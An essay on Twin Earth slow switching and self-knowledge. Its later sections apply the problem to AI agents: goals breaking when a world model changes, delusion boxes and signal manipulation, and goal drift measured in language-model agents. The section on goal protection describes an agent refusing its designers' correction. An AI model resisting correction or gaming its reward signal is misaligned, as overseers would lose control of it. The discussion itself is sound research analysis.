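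De Sá Pereira accepts the consequences. He thinks that only a person's formal abilities, such as the ability to follow a rule of inference, are in her head, and that which reasoning she carries out depends on her surroundings and her community. From Peter's own point of view he isn't to blame, but from a social point of view his reasoning is invalid. This position is consistent, but it gives Peter very little control over his own arguments. The traveller's mistake about "end" is compatible with Sorensen's distinction. It shows that the same words can express an intrinsic fallacy for one person and an extrinsic one for another, depending on whether the person could have noticed the change by reflection.

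### Whether internalists do better

Pérez Otero (2014), in *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed*, held that Peter's case is a challenge for every theory of content, that externalists have more promising ways to answer it than internalists do, and that it may count as evidence for externalism. Boghossian accepted only the first of these claims.

Boghossian himself suggests that internalists judge Peter's reasoning by a narrow, "syntactic" standard. By this standard, two of Peter's thoughts share a part if he uses the same mental symbol in both, whatever that symbol refers to. His inference about Pavarotti then has the valid form he takes it to have, so he is rational to make it. Boghossian claims only that this approach isn't obviously worse off than the replies available to externalists, not that it is free of problems.

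One problem is that a syntactically valid inference can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, as Peter's does if his premises are about two men. We normally want our reasoning to be valid because validity guarantees that this won't happen. An internalist can answer that the syntactic standard measures how well Peter reasons, while whether his conclusion is true depends on the world. But this is close to believing in logical luck, which also separates how well Peter reasoned from whether his inference preserved truth.

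The syntactic standard also requires people to know when they are using the same symbol twice, and spelling isn't a reliable guide. If it were, the argument about death would be valid, since "end" is spelled the same throughout. The internalist has to say that the careless reasoner has two mental symbols for "end" and that Peter has one for "Pavarotti". Murez argues in *The transparency of mental vehicles* that people may be unable to tell by introspection whether they are using one symbol or two. On some internalist views, the mental file a thinker uses distinguishes one way of thinking about a thing from another. Although files are part of her psychology, she may use two while believing she is using one.

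De Sá Pereira gives an example that doesn't depend on files. A person looks at a yellow cube and thinks of it as "that cube". Later she sees an exactly similar cube in the same place and thinks of it as "that cube" too. He doubts that she could tell by introspection alone whether she had one concept or two, even if the contents of her thoughts depended only on what was inside her head.

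## What evidence could reveal the shift

If Oscar can't tell by reflection that his concept of water has changed, he might still find out by investigating. A stranger could tell him about the move, or a chemist could analyse what comes out of his taps, but neither would be telling him about his concept.

### Three discoveries

After twenty years on Twin Earth, Oscar could discover three things:

- Someone moved him from one planet to another.
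- The liquid in his taps isn't the one he grew up with.
- His concept of water no longer refers to what it used to.

He could learn about the move without learning that the liquid is different. If the stranger shows him a film of the journey, he may assume that both planets have water, as someone moving to Canada would assume that Canada has water. He could also learn that his taps supply XYZ without suspecting a move. He would probably think that his teachers had got the formula wrong or that he had misremembered it.

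Even if he learns both facts, along with the date of the move and the full chemistry of the two liquids, he can't work out what his word "water" refers to unless he knows what makes a word refer to one liquid rather than another. Philosophers disagree about that even when they agree about every detail of his history.

Boghossian's argument about inference relied on the principle that a mental word refers to whatever typically causes the perceptions that lead a thinker to use it. Moya, in *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, calls this causal externalism and rejects it. He imagines having saved for years to buy a three-carat diamond, which he keeps in a glass case. A thief replaces it with zircon that Moya can't tell from the diamond. From then on, zircon causes the thoughts he has when he looks at the case. If the principle were right, his belief that he owns a diamond would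 eventually become true again, because it would now be about zircon. Moya thinks this is plainly wrong, since he still wants a diamond and no longer has one.

Moya adds that, shortly before the theft, the man had moved to a country where people speak English but swap the words "diamond" and "zircon". This is meant to meet the objection that his word keeps its meaning only because his neighbours still use "diamond" for diamonds. If he found out about the swap but not about the theft, he would start telling people that he owned a wonderful zircon, changing the word so that he could go on saying the same thing. Moya infers that the man's concept hadn't changed before he learned of the swap.

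His own view, which he calls normative externalism, is that the samples people use in teaching a word set the standard for using it correctly. A speaker defers to the community in which he learned the word unless he has a positive reason not to. Oscar learned "water" on Earth and hasn't learned it again since, so his word still refers to H2O. He is right that he means the same by "water" as he always did, even though he is wrong about what is in his glass.

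The diamond example is a good reason to doubt that a new cause is enough to change a concept. It is less persuasive about Oscar, who drinks, washes and cooks with XYZ every day and talks about it with everyone he knows, whereas someone can own a false diamond for decades and rarely need the word "diamond". Moya also accepts that a child who moved while still learning "water" would end up with a concept covering both liquids, and it isn't obvious when someone has finished learning a word.

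The table shows what Oscar would have to find out under each of three views of reference. The third is Jackman's suggestion, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, that words for natural kinds become more general instead of switching referents.

| What "water" refers to | What Oscar needs to find out | Result after a long stay |
|---|---|---|
| The typical cause of his "water" thoughts | Which liquid he has been dealing with, and for how long | XYZ |
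| Whatever matches the samples he learned from | Where he was when he learned the word | H2O |
| A more general kind found in both places | Whether his use has widened | Both liquids |

Oscar can investigate everything in the middle column, but no chemical test or travel record will tell him which row is correct.

### Why ordinary experience doesn't help

Twenty years of drinking and washing give Oscar no evidence about the liquid, and probability theory explains why. When someone observes something, she should multiply her previous odds for a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

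Suppose the hypothesis is that Oscar has moved to a planet where the lakes contain XYZ. The liquid in his glass is clear and nearly tasteless, but he would be just as likely to observe this if it were H2O, because Putnam designed the example that way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds that he has moved stay the same however many glasses he drinks. Introspection doesn't change the odds either, since his thoughts would feel equally familiar on either planet.

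Some illustrative numbers show the difference a chemical test makes. Suppose Oscar starts by giving a switch a probability of 1 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 99. He then uses a test for XYZ that comes out positive for 95 per cent of XYZ samples and 5 per cent of H2O samples. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 19 to 99, which is a probability of 19/118, or about 16 per cent.

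The figure is only sixteen per cent, even with such a good test, because few people in Oscar's position have moved. Among 10,000 of them, 100 would have moved, and 95 of those would get a positive result. Of the 9,900 who hadn't moved, 495 would also get one. So only 95 of the 590 people with positive results would have moved.

| Evidence (author's illustration) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a switch afterwards |
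|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand ordinary glasses | 1 | 1% |
| One positive test | 19 | 16% |
| Two independent positive tests | 361 | 78% |
| Three independent positive tests | 6,859 | 99% |
| One negative test | 1/19 | 0.05% |

The repeated tests have to be independent. If the first result came from a faulty batch of chemicals, a second test using the same batch may well repeat the mistake.

Oscar also has to ask the right question. If he takes a bottle of the local liquid to a laboratory on Twin Earth and asks whether it contains water, the chemist will compare it with her reference sample, which is XYZ, and say yes. A chemist on Earth would also say yes to a bottle of H2O. The answer is the same on both planets, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. He needs a test that distinguishes H2O from XYZ whatever the local people call them, and some reason to think that he grew up with H2O.

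The argument depends on the two liquids being exactly alike in everyday use. If each of a thousand independent observations were just 1 per cent more likely with XYZ than with H2O, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 21,000. That would raise Oscar's probability that the liquid is XYZ from 1 per cent to above 99 per cent, but only if he knew about the difference.

An externalist might object that Oscar has better evidence than how things seem. If he is on Earth, he is thinking about water, and perhaps that fact is part of his evidence. On the replacement account, he couldn't have that thought after a long stay on Twin Earth, so this evidence would rule out a completed switch. But on Twin Earth he would reason in the same words and conclude just as confidently that nobody had moved him. Even someone who thinks his evidence differs on the two planets should hesitate to call this a way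 of finding out whether a switch has occurred.

Chemical tests also can't show directly that a concept has changed. Suppose Oscar is now certain about the move and both liquids, and is 60 per cent confident that typical causes determine reference and 40 per cent confident in Moya's view. If his concept has changed on the first view but not on the second, he should be 60 per cent confident that it has changed. Testing the taps again won't alter that figure, because the two views don't differ about what is in the taps.

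### A traveller who knows that switches happen

Suppose a reliable stranger tells Oscar that he has moved between the two planets several times, but not when he moved or which planet he is on today. Boghossian used a traveller like Oscar to ask about past thoughts. Goldberg and Moya each pointed out that asking about the present thought instead leaves memory out of the argument.

Oscar thinks that water is delicious, and says that he is thinking it. He now recognises that his words may be about water or about twater, and he can't tell which by reflection alone. He therefore meets the condition in Goldberg's premise about open interpretations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle of knowing identification. Goldberg concludes that Oscar doesn't know by reflection alone what he is thinking.

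Brueckner replied in 1999 that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge of content. Oscar can't say which of two thoughts he is having, but his judgment that he is thinking that water is delicious is self-verifying and may still be knowledge. Goldberg answers that Oscar now knows about the alternative, so he must rule it out even on a theory that requires people to rule out only relevant alternatives. In the same way, a driver who has read about the painted barns must check before she calls something a barn. Brueckner also rejected this argument in 2000.

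Dorit Bar-On offers some support for Brueckner's side in *Externalism and Self-Knowledge: Content, Use, and Expression*, which compares knowing what one is thinking with knowing that it is oneself who is sitting down. Suppose that Anna is sitting in a room with her identical twin. She might not be able to tell herself from her twin in a photograph, but she doesn't wonder whether she is the one sitting down. She didn't find out by recognising anybody, so she can't have recognised the wrong person. If Oscar likewise doesn't identify his thought by any inner mark, it may not matter that another thought has the same marks.

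However, Anna's word "I" has only one interpretation when she uses it, whereas Oscar has good reason to think his word "water" has two. If he wanted to order water from a catalogue that listed both H2O and XYZ, he wouldn't know which to choose. A woman in 1750 couldn't have chosen between the formulas either, but she could have pointed to her well and asked for whatever was in it. Oscar can point to his tap or describe the pond he fell into as a child, but he doesn't know which of these fixes what he now means. In this respect he seems worse off than someone who merely knows no chemistry, which supports Goldberg.

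Moya distinguishes strong discrimination, which is knowingly identifying one's water thoughts as water thoughts, from weak discrimination, which is merely not taking water thoughts and twater thoughts to be of the same type. Before he met the stranger, Oscar failed even the weak requirement because he assumed that all his "water" thoughts were alike. After hearing the truth, he no longer assumes this, so he is better off by Moya's weak standard, though by Goldberg's principle he has lost knowledge.

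Goldberg's argument threatens the knowledge that Descartes expected to keep of his own thoughts even if a demon deceived him. Parent calls this knowledge "skeptic immune". Goldberg doesn't claim that the argument refutes armchair self-knowledge in general.

Goldberg (2000) argues in *Externalism and Authoritative Knowledge of Content* that correctly reporting a present thought isn't enough to know its content. He bases this distinction on real cases involving memory, with no travel between planets. If he is right, Brueckner can't defend Oscar's knowledge just by pointing out that Oscar's report is bound to be true.

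### Whether anyone can state the doubt

Gary Ebbs objected in 1996 that a sceptic who raises this doubt has to use the very words he is doubting. His target is the argument that people lack what Brueckner and Ebbs, in *Debating Self-Knowledge*, call minimal self-knowledge, which is knowing without empirical inquiry what thoughts one's own utterances express. Suppose that Oscar puts the sceptic's case about himself:

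1. If I am on Earth, my sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet.
2. If I am on Twin Earth, it expresses the thought that twater is wet.
3. I can't know from the armchair which of these thoughts it expresses.

The third premise applies to "water is wet" wherever Oscar uses those words, including at the end of the first premise. So if the third premise is true, he doesn't know what the first one means without empirical investigation. Ebbs concludes that Oscar can hardly be justified in accepting the first premise, and that nobody could justifiably accept all the premises at once.

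Brueckner replied in *Is scepticism about self-knowledge incoherent?* (1997). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer is that Oscar can see that the first premise is true without knowing exactly what it means. Whatever "water" refers to, it seems safe to say that "water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet. Similarly, someone who has no idea how many a billion is can know that "billion" stands for a billion.

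Ebbs answered in 2001 with an example of a "weird world". Suppose that Oscar lives among lakes of H2O and that his word "water" refers to H2O, but that his word "Earth" refers to Twin Earth. His first premise then says that if he is on Twin Earth, "water is wet" expresses a thought about H2O. That is false, because on Twin Earth the sentence would express a thought about XYZ. Oscar can't rule out from the armchair that he is in such a world, so he can't be sure that his first premise is true. (Logicians sometimes count any "if" sentence as true when its first half is false, and on that reading the premise survives, since Oscar isn't on the planet he calls "Earth". But the sceptic wants to say what his words would mean on each planet, so he can't use that reading.)

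In 2003 Brueckner offered the sceptic a dilemma about whether "water is wet" expresses the thought Oscar takes it to express. If it does, the first premise is true and the sceptical argument against self-knowledge stands. If it doesn't, Oscar is wrong about what his own sentence expresses, so he doesn't know it. Brueckner also suggested that the sceptic needn't accept the premises himself. He could assume that people do know what their words express, show that this assumption leads to its own denial, and reject it.

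Ebbs wasn't satisfied with either suggestion. He pointed out in 2005 that a sceptic who allows that the first premise may be false can't justifiably claim that the original argument is sound. Brueckner replied two years later that the sceptic can rely on the dilemma instead, as a separate argument. In their 2012 book, Ebbs asked why anyone should accept the third premise. The reason seems to be that "water is wet" might express a different thought from the one it expresses on Earth. That reason takes for granted what the first premise says about Earth, so a sceptic who has given up the first premise has lost his reason for the third. Brueckner responded again.

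Ebbs has found a real difficulty for anyone who wants to doubt all his words at once and still argue. But even if he is right, his objection limits only what Oscar can justifiably say about his own case. It doesn't show that Oscar's concept hasn't changed. Someone who has followed Oscar from planet to planet, and whose own words are not in question, could still describe the change.

Moya describes a similar circle. If people had to know that their beliefs about the world were true before they could know what they believed, they could never begin, because they couldn't check a belief without knowing what it was. Oscar is better off in practice, because most of his words aren't in doubt. Both planets have bottles and taps, for example, so he can ask whether the liquid in an old bottle is the same as the liquid in his tap without using the word "water".

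### Putting the records in order

Once Oscar knows that there are two liquids, he can give them different names, such as "H2O" and "XYZ", or label the bottles "old" and "new". This settles what he will mean from now on without requiring him to decide what he meant before. If he has a sealed bottle from Earth, he can have both liquids analysed side by side. Without one, he has to rely on descriptions, and nearly every description he remembers fits both liquids, so an old chemistry textbook would help more than an accurate memory of how the lake looked.

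His existing notes and memories are harder to sort. A note's date is a useful clue but can mislead, because people often write down things they learned long before. Suppose Oscar moved once, at thirty, and finds these entries in a notebook he kept at forty.

| Entry (invented) | Where the information came from | Which liquid it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "Swam in cold water before breakfast" | A swim that morning | XYZ |
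| "Fell into the water when I was six" | A memory of Earth | H2O |
| "Water boils at 100 degrees" | A school lesson on Earth and a kettle on Twin Earth | Both, so he should measure each |
| "Water ruins this kind of varnish" | He can't remember | Unknown until he finds the source or tests both |

All four entries have the same date, so he has to trace each one to its source. If he had moved repeatedly, he would also need a record of where he was and when. Goldberg's rules for interpreting a traveller similarly use the event he is reporting and his reasons for a belief, but they are meant to determine what his words meant.

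Oscar can correct the notebook without answering that question. Someone who thinks his concept had changed by the time he was forty may say the entry about his childhood fall was false when he wrote it. Moya would say the entry about the morning swim was false. They can still agree that he swam in XYZ at forty and fell into H2O at six, and the corrected notebook should record both facts.

The same method works for real words with two meanings. Suzy can look up "billion" and learn that Australia and the United States used it differently. She can then correct both figures if she remembers which country each came from. If she remembers only that she read "13 billion" somewhere, the figure could mean either of two numbers, and she will have to find the article again.

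## Goals of an agent whose environment or world model changes

Suppose Oscar resolved as a young man to always keep ten litres of water in his cellar. Twenty years after the move, the cellar holds ten litres of twater, and he believes he is still keeping his resolution. Whether he is right depends on what the resolution is about.

Designers of artificial agents face a practical version of this problem. They often state an agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that meet the goal better. The agent also has a world model (or ontology), which represents the possible states of its environment and how they change. If the utility function refers to things in the model, the goal can go wrong in two ways.

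Suppose a robot's goal is to store ten litres of water. If someone moves the robot to Twin Earth overnight, its environment changes but its model of the world stays the same. If it stays on Earth and learns chemistry, only its model changes. The robot can notice this second change more easily, because it has an old model and a new one to compare. Most of the technical work is about changes to the model.

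### Translating a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model and its goal may not be well defined in the new one. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined in its model by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it then has no way to apply its goal.

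The designers could rewrite the goal by hand only if they understood the new model, and an agent may learn a model that nobody else can understand. De Blanc therefore looked for an automatic way to translate the goal.

He works with finite state models, which have a limited number of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model enters its next state, and the agent then receives an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Another matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each observation in each state.

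The utility function *U* assigns a number to each state of the old model. To extend *U* to the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities, so the new utility function is written *U*∘φ. For example, if a new state has a 0.7 probability of corresponding to an old state with utility 10 and a 0.3 probability of corresponding to one with utility 0, its utility is 7.

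De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what their states are called. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if the structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

To find such a map, he adds a second one, φ⁻¹, which goes from the old states to the new ones and needn't be an exact inverse. He then checks how well each model can imitate the other. The agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, working out the result there and translating it back. This should agree with what the new model itself predicts, so φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The two models should also predict the same observations, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁. With the same checks in the other direction,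 the best maps are those that minimise this total:

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all outcomes, and de Blanc adds up the results for all the columns of a matrix. It is zero if the two match exactly, and it is never negative. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes clash. The observation terms above follow de Blanc's description in words.)

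### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is worth 1, while the other places are worth 0.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and the best of ten runs gave the following map.

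| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

So the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less natural answer, that it should stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. That answer fits the observations badly. If the new fourth place corresponded to the old right end, the agent should see the right end when it stood there, and it doesn't.

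The middle place matches no old place exactly, so the map splits it almost equally between two of them. If the goal had been to stand in the old second place, the new second place would be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

De Blanc points out that translating a place into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. His figures show this for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle, which comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. Predictions from the middle are also poor. A step right from there always leads to the fourth place, but when we use his matrices to work out the prediction through the old model, the fourth place gets a probability of about 36 per cent and the right end about 50 per cent. These errors do no harm when the goal is at the end of the corridor, but a goal in the middle would be much less secure.

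De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions.

### When the two models are identical

De Blanc designed his method for a change of model. Applying it to a slow switch shows something that it can't detect. (This is the author's inference, not a result in de Blanc's paper.)

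The robot might have a very simple model with two states, in which its tank is either empty or holds ten litres. Filling always leads to a full tank, draining always leads to an empty one, and a gauge correctly shows 0 or 10. A full tank is worth 10 and an empty one 0.

Now someone moves the robot to Twin Earth, where it learns a second model from scratch. Filling, draining and the gauge all work as before, so *T*₁ˣ = *T*₀ˣ for both actions, and *A*₁ = *A*₀. Let φ and φ⁻¹ both be the identity map, which matches each state with itself. Then:

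- φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ = *T*₀ˣ = *T*₁ˣ, so the predictions about actions match exactly.
- *A*₀φ = *A*₀ = *A*₁, so the predictions about observations match exactly.
- The same holds in the other direction, so the total mismatch is zero.
- *U*∘φ = *U*, so every state keeps its old value.

The divergence is never negative, so no other map could do better. The tank now holds a different liquid, but the robot has translated its goal perfectly by de Blanc's standard, and nothing in the result suggests a problem.

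A more detailed model wouldn't help if the extra details were the same on both planets, because the proof works for any number of states. The robot's ordinary observations also couldn't give it evidence for one planet over the other, because the matrices are identical. In practice the robot wouldn't compare the models at all, because it would have no reason to replace the one it had.

A better search program wouldn't help either, because the map it would find relates the two models only to each other, not to the world. De Blanc requires two models with the same structure to correspond state for state, which is sensible for comparing models, and these two do. But for an externalist, what the state "full" represents depends partly on which liquid the robot was dealing with when it acquired the model, and the matrices don't record that.

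### When the new model includes both liquids

Suppose someone tells the robot about the two planets, and it adopts a model with four states: empty on Earth, full on Earth, empty on Twin Earth and full on Twin Earth. Filling and draining never move the robot from one planet to the other, and the gauge shows the same readings on both.

To match the gauge readings, φ has to send both full states to the single old full state. The best φ⁻¹ then divides the old full state equally between the two planets. Two actions and four starting states make eight cases, and in each one the translated prediction gives the correct planet a probability of only one half. Each case adds ln 2 to the total mismatch, which rises from zero to about 5.5.

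So the robot can now tell that its two models differ, but *U*∘φ gives a tank of twater the same value as a tank of water. The method counts twater as good enough only because the gauge readings are the same.

A chemical test would make the difference more obvious without settling the question. Suppose the robot's sensors include a strip that turns red in XYZ, and the old model gave red no chance of appearing. The robot would know that its old model was wrong, but the mismatch would be infinite for every map it tried, so de Blanc's criterion couldn't choose between them.

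Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar question in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, where an agent has the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Designers who knew about atoms but not about nuclei might have it count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When it learned about nuclei, it would make sense to count nuclei with six protons instead. Yudkowsky calls this the utility rebinding problem and writes that nobody has a formula for it. De Blanc's map makes a similar change, but only in models as small as the corridor.

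A formula might still leave the agent unsure about carbon-14, which has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The old model didn't distinguish the two, so examining it won't show whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky compares this with asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, once they know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of those parts. To answer such questions, one has to decide what matters as well as learn more facts. The agent can at least see the question because it knows that there are two kinds of carbon, whereas the robot on Twin Earth may keep filling its tank without noticing that a similar question arises.

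Keeping the old model doesn't avoid the problem. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. To explain the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. The agent's definition of diamond hasn't changed, but it no longer has a reason to make the diamonds its designers wanted.

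One remedy is for the agent to stop and consult its programmers when its old goal has more than one reasonable translation. This seems sensible and would settle the carbon-14 case if the programmers could decide. But Yudkowsky warns that the agent might also have trouble finding the programmers in its new model if its old one had defined them as things made of carbon atoms. The remedy also wouldn't help a robot that had moved without learning anything new, since it would have no second translation to ask about.

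### Three things a goal could be tied to

In the traveller's case, the environment changes but the model doesn't. What counts toward the robot's goal then depends on what the designers tied the goal to. They could have tied it to the samples of water they used on Earth, so that only the same liquid counts. They could also have tied it to whatever now fills lakes, comes out of taps and quenches thirst, as water did on Earth, or to the robot's percepts, in this case its gauge readings.

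| What the goal is tied to (author's illustration) | Ten litres of water on Earth | Ten litres of twater on Twin Earth | Empty tank, gauge jammed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original samples | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Whatever now plays the role | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The gauge reading | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The table shows what each outcome is worth according to the goal, which may differ from what the robot expects. A robot whose goal is tied to the original samples will also fill its tank with twater and expect to score 10, because it takes the liquid to be water. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* relies on this distinction between how well things are going by a person's own values and how well she thinks they are going. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and someone can smile without being happy. What people value therefore depends partly on what is inside things, which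 can differ even when they look the same.

All three robots would behave the same way on Twin Earth. Each would fill its tank, read 10 on the gauge and report that it was storing ten litres of water. We couldn't tell which goal a robot had by watching it. Wentworth likewise argues that we can't work out a person's values from her behaviour alone, since she acts on her estimates.

If the robots learned about the move, the first would empty its tank and look for H2O, while the second and third would keep the twater. An empty tank with a jammed gauge would satisfy the third robot's goal just as well.

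A robot whose concept of water underwent a slow switch wouldn't fit any single row of the table. On the replacement account, ten litres of twater would be worth 0 to the robot in the first week and 10 after twenty years, but its records would show a score of 10 throughout.

### When the change does harm

Whether the change matters depends on why somebody wanted the water. If the tank is an emergency supply for people to drink, the change is harmless because twater will do. If the designers planned to split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, the tank may be useless. If a museum wants to preserve water from a particular lake, twater won't do, even if it works equally well for every other purpose.

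Tying the goal to the original samples isn't always safer. If the robot looking after the drinking supply had such a goal and learned about the move, it would pour away a good supply and might find nothing to replace it. Designers could avoid this by stating the purpose of the water as well as its name. However, people who have never heard of XYZ may not have decided which liquid they want, so there may be no decision for the robot to discover.

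Wentworth describes the general problem as finding which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model. There may be none, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. But he thinks that some concepts do correspond to real patterns. Even an alien with a very different model could recognise trees, because you can learn a good deal about one tree by examining another. This is a plausible test of whether a concept corresponds to anything. It doesn't help the robot choose between water and twater, because you can learn as much about one glass of twater by examining another as you can with water.

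### Goals that depend on a learned model

De Blanc mentions a well-known reason to reject tying an agent's goal to its percepts. Designers care about what the agent does to its environment, and a signal such as a gauge reading is only a proxy for that. It may be easier for the agent to manipulate the signal than to produce the effect the designers want.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem in 2011 by imagining a delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. They argued that several kinds of agent would use it. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposed a way to prevent this. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states of that model, including states it can't observe directly.

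In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them, and its goal is to set one of its actions to match the third. It can usually work out the third because that variable always takes the value that one of the observed variables had a step earlier. The agent could also replace its observations with values it chooses, but it would then lose track of the variable it needs to match. It would expect a lower score from doing this, so it leaves its observations alone.

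In his second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it does observe. The variable is predictable on three steps out of four and random on the fourth, so an agent that keeps watching scores 0.875 on average. If it feeds itself false observations, its average falls to 0.5.

The designers can't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they have to describe the thing they care about and let the agent find a match. In the first example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". For a real agent, it might be a person's name, address and some photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard adds that the match may change as the agent learns, and that the utility function refers to the variable in the agent's model, "rather than the variable in the actual environment".

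That last point limits how much his proposal can help with a slow switch. Suppose somebody replaced the mechanism behind the third variable with another that followed the same rules. The agent would learn the same equations, match the same description to the same part of its model and calculate the same utility. A robot built this way would object to a jammed gauge if its model represented the gauge and the tank separately, but it could still accept twater. To tie its goal to the original samples, the designers would need a description such as "the same liquid as in this sealed bottle" and a model for the robot in which the two liquids differed.

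Hibbard introduces his idea with the example of his own dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he judges that they are reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. If someone had secretly replaced them with dogs that looked and behaved exactly the same, he would judge the replacements just as happy, but he would surely want his own dogs back once he found out. People care which particular dogs they have, though they may not care which liquid fills the tank as long as they can drink it.

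Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. This is meant to stop an agent from raising its score by corrupting the human values it is supposed to serve. For the robot, the judges would still be the designers on Earth, not neighbours on Twin Earth who have always been content with XYZ. But the designers might also approve of the full tank unless the robot could tell them what was in it.

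### An agent that protects its goal

Many researchers expect a capable agent to protect its own goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self still pursues it. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when it holds. They assume that an agent can rewrite its own utility function, and they compare three ways in which it might evaluate the future:

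- A hedonistic agent evaluates each future outcome by the utility function that it will have at the time.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but ignores how a change would affect its later actions.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and takes those effects into account.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that changes its utility function. A hedonistic agent uses the command to give every outcome maximum utility, and loses interest in chess. An ignorant agent doesn't care whether its utility function changes, so it may change it by accident. A realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, because it now values winning and predicts that its future self would stop trying to win if the function changed.

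Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will keep acting optimally by its original goal, whatever changes it makes to itself. Hibbard had proved the weaker result that an agent of this general kind has at least one optimal way of acting that leaves its goal unchanged.

The theorem about realistic agents applies to changes that an agent makes through its own actions, and it assumes that the agent knows what those actions will do. Under these conditions, a robot that valued only H2O would refuse to start valuing XYZ. The theorem doesn't apply to a slow switch, because the traveller doesn't choose a new goal or know that anyone has moved her.

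The utility functions in the theorem also depend only on the agent's history of actions and percepts. If the robot's history on Twin Earth is exactly what it would have been on Earth, any such function assigns the same value in both cases. The robot can therefore protect its utility function perfectly without protecting the function's connection to H2O.

Protecting a goal could make a completed switch harder to undo. Suppose the robot's goal has come to be about XYZ, and its designers discover this and offer to change it back. If the robot evaluates the offer by its current goal, a tank of twater is worth 10 and a tank of H2O is worth nothing. It predicts that the change would make it stop collecting twater, so it has a reason to refuse. If someone had told it about the two liquids before the move, the same reasoning would have led it to resist the move.

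Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specify the original utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. A slow switch would create the same problem even if the designers had specified the goal correctly at first.

### Measurements of drift

Researchers have recently begun to measure whether language models keep to the goals they receive. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline, either when other goals compete for its attention or after it has pursued another goal as a means to its own. The method can follow an agent over more than 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. All the agents tested tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and something in the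 environment pushed them towards another goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents are better at resisting this pressure. In a stock-trading simulation, agents instructed to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal even under pressure. But when the experimenters first gave them a record of weaker agents drifting from their goal, the recent agents often drifted too and failed to correct it.

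Both studies measure changes in behaviour, so neither shows that a slow switch occurred, though the second finding may seem close to one because the agent picks up a new goal from its surroundings without being told to. An agent that starts pursuing something other than profit may still mean the same by "profit" as before, just as a person who gives up storing water hasn't changed what she means by "water".

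The opposite case is closer to Oscar's. Suppose an agent manages a fund and tracks the fund's profits through a data feed. The feed then switches to another fund's profits, with the same label and format and similar figures. The agent keeps trying to raise the number. A test that compared its behaviour with the baseline would find no drift, even though the number no longer measures its client's profits.

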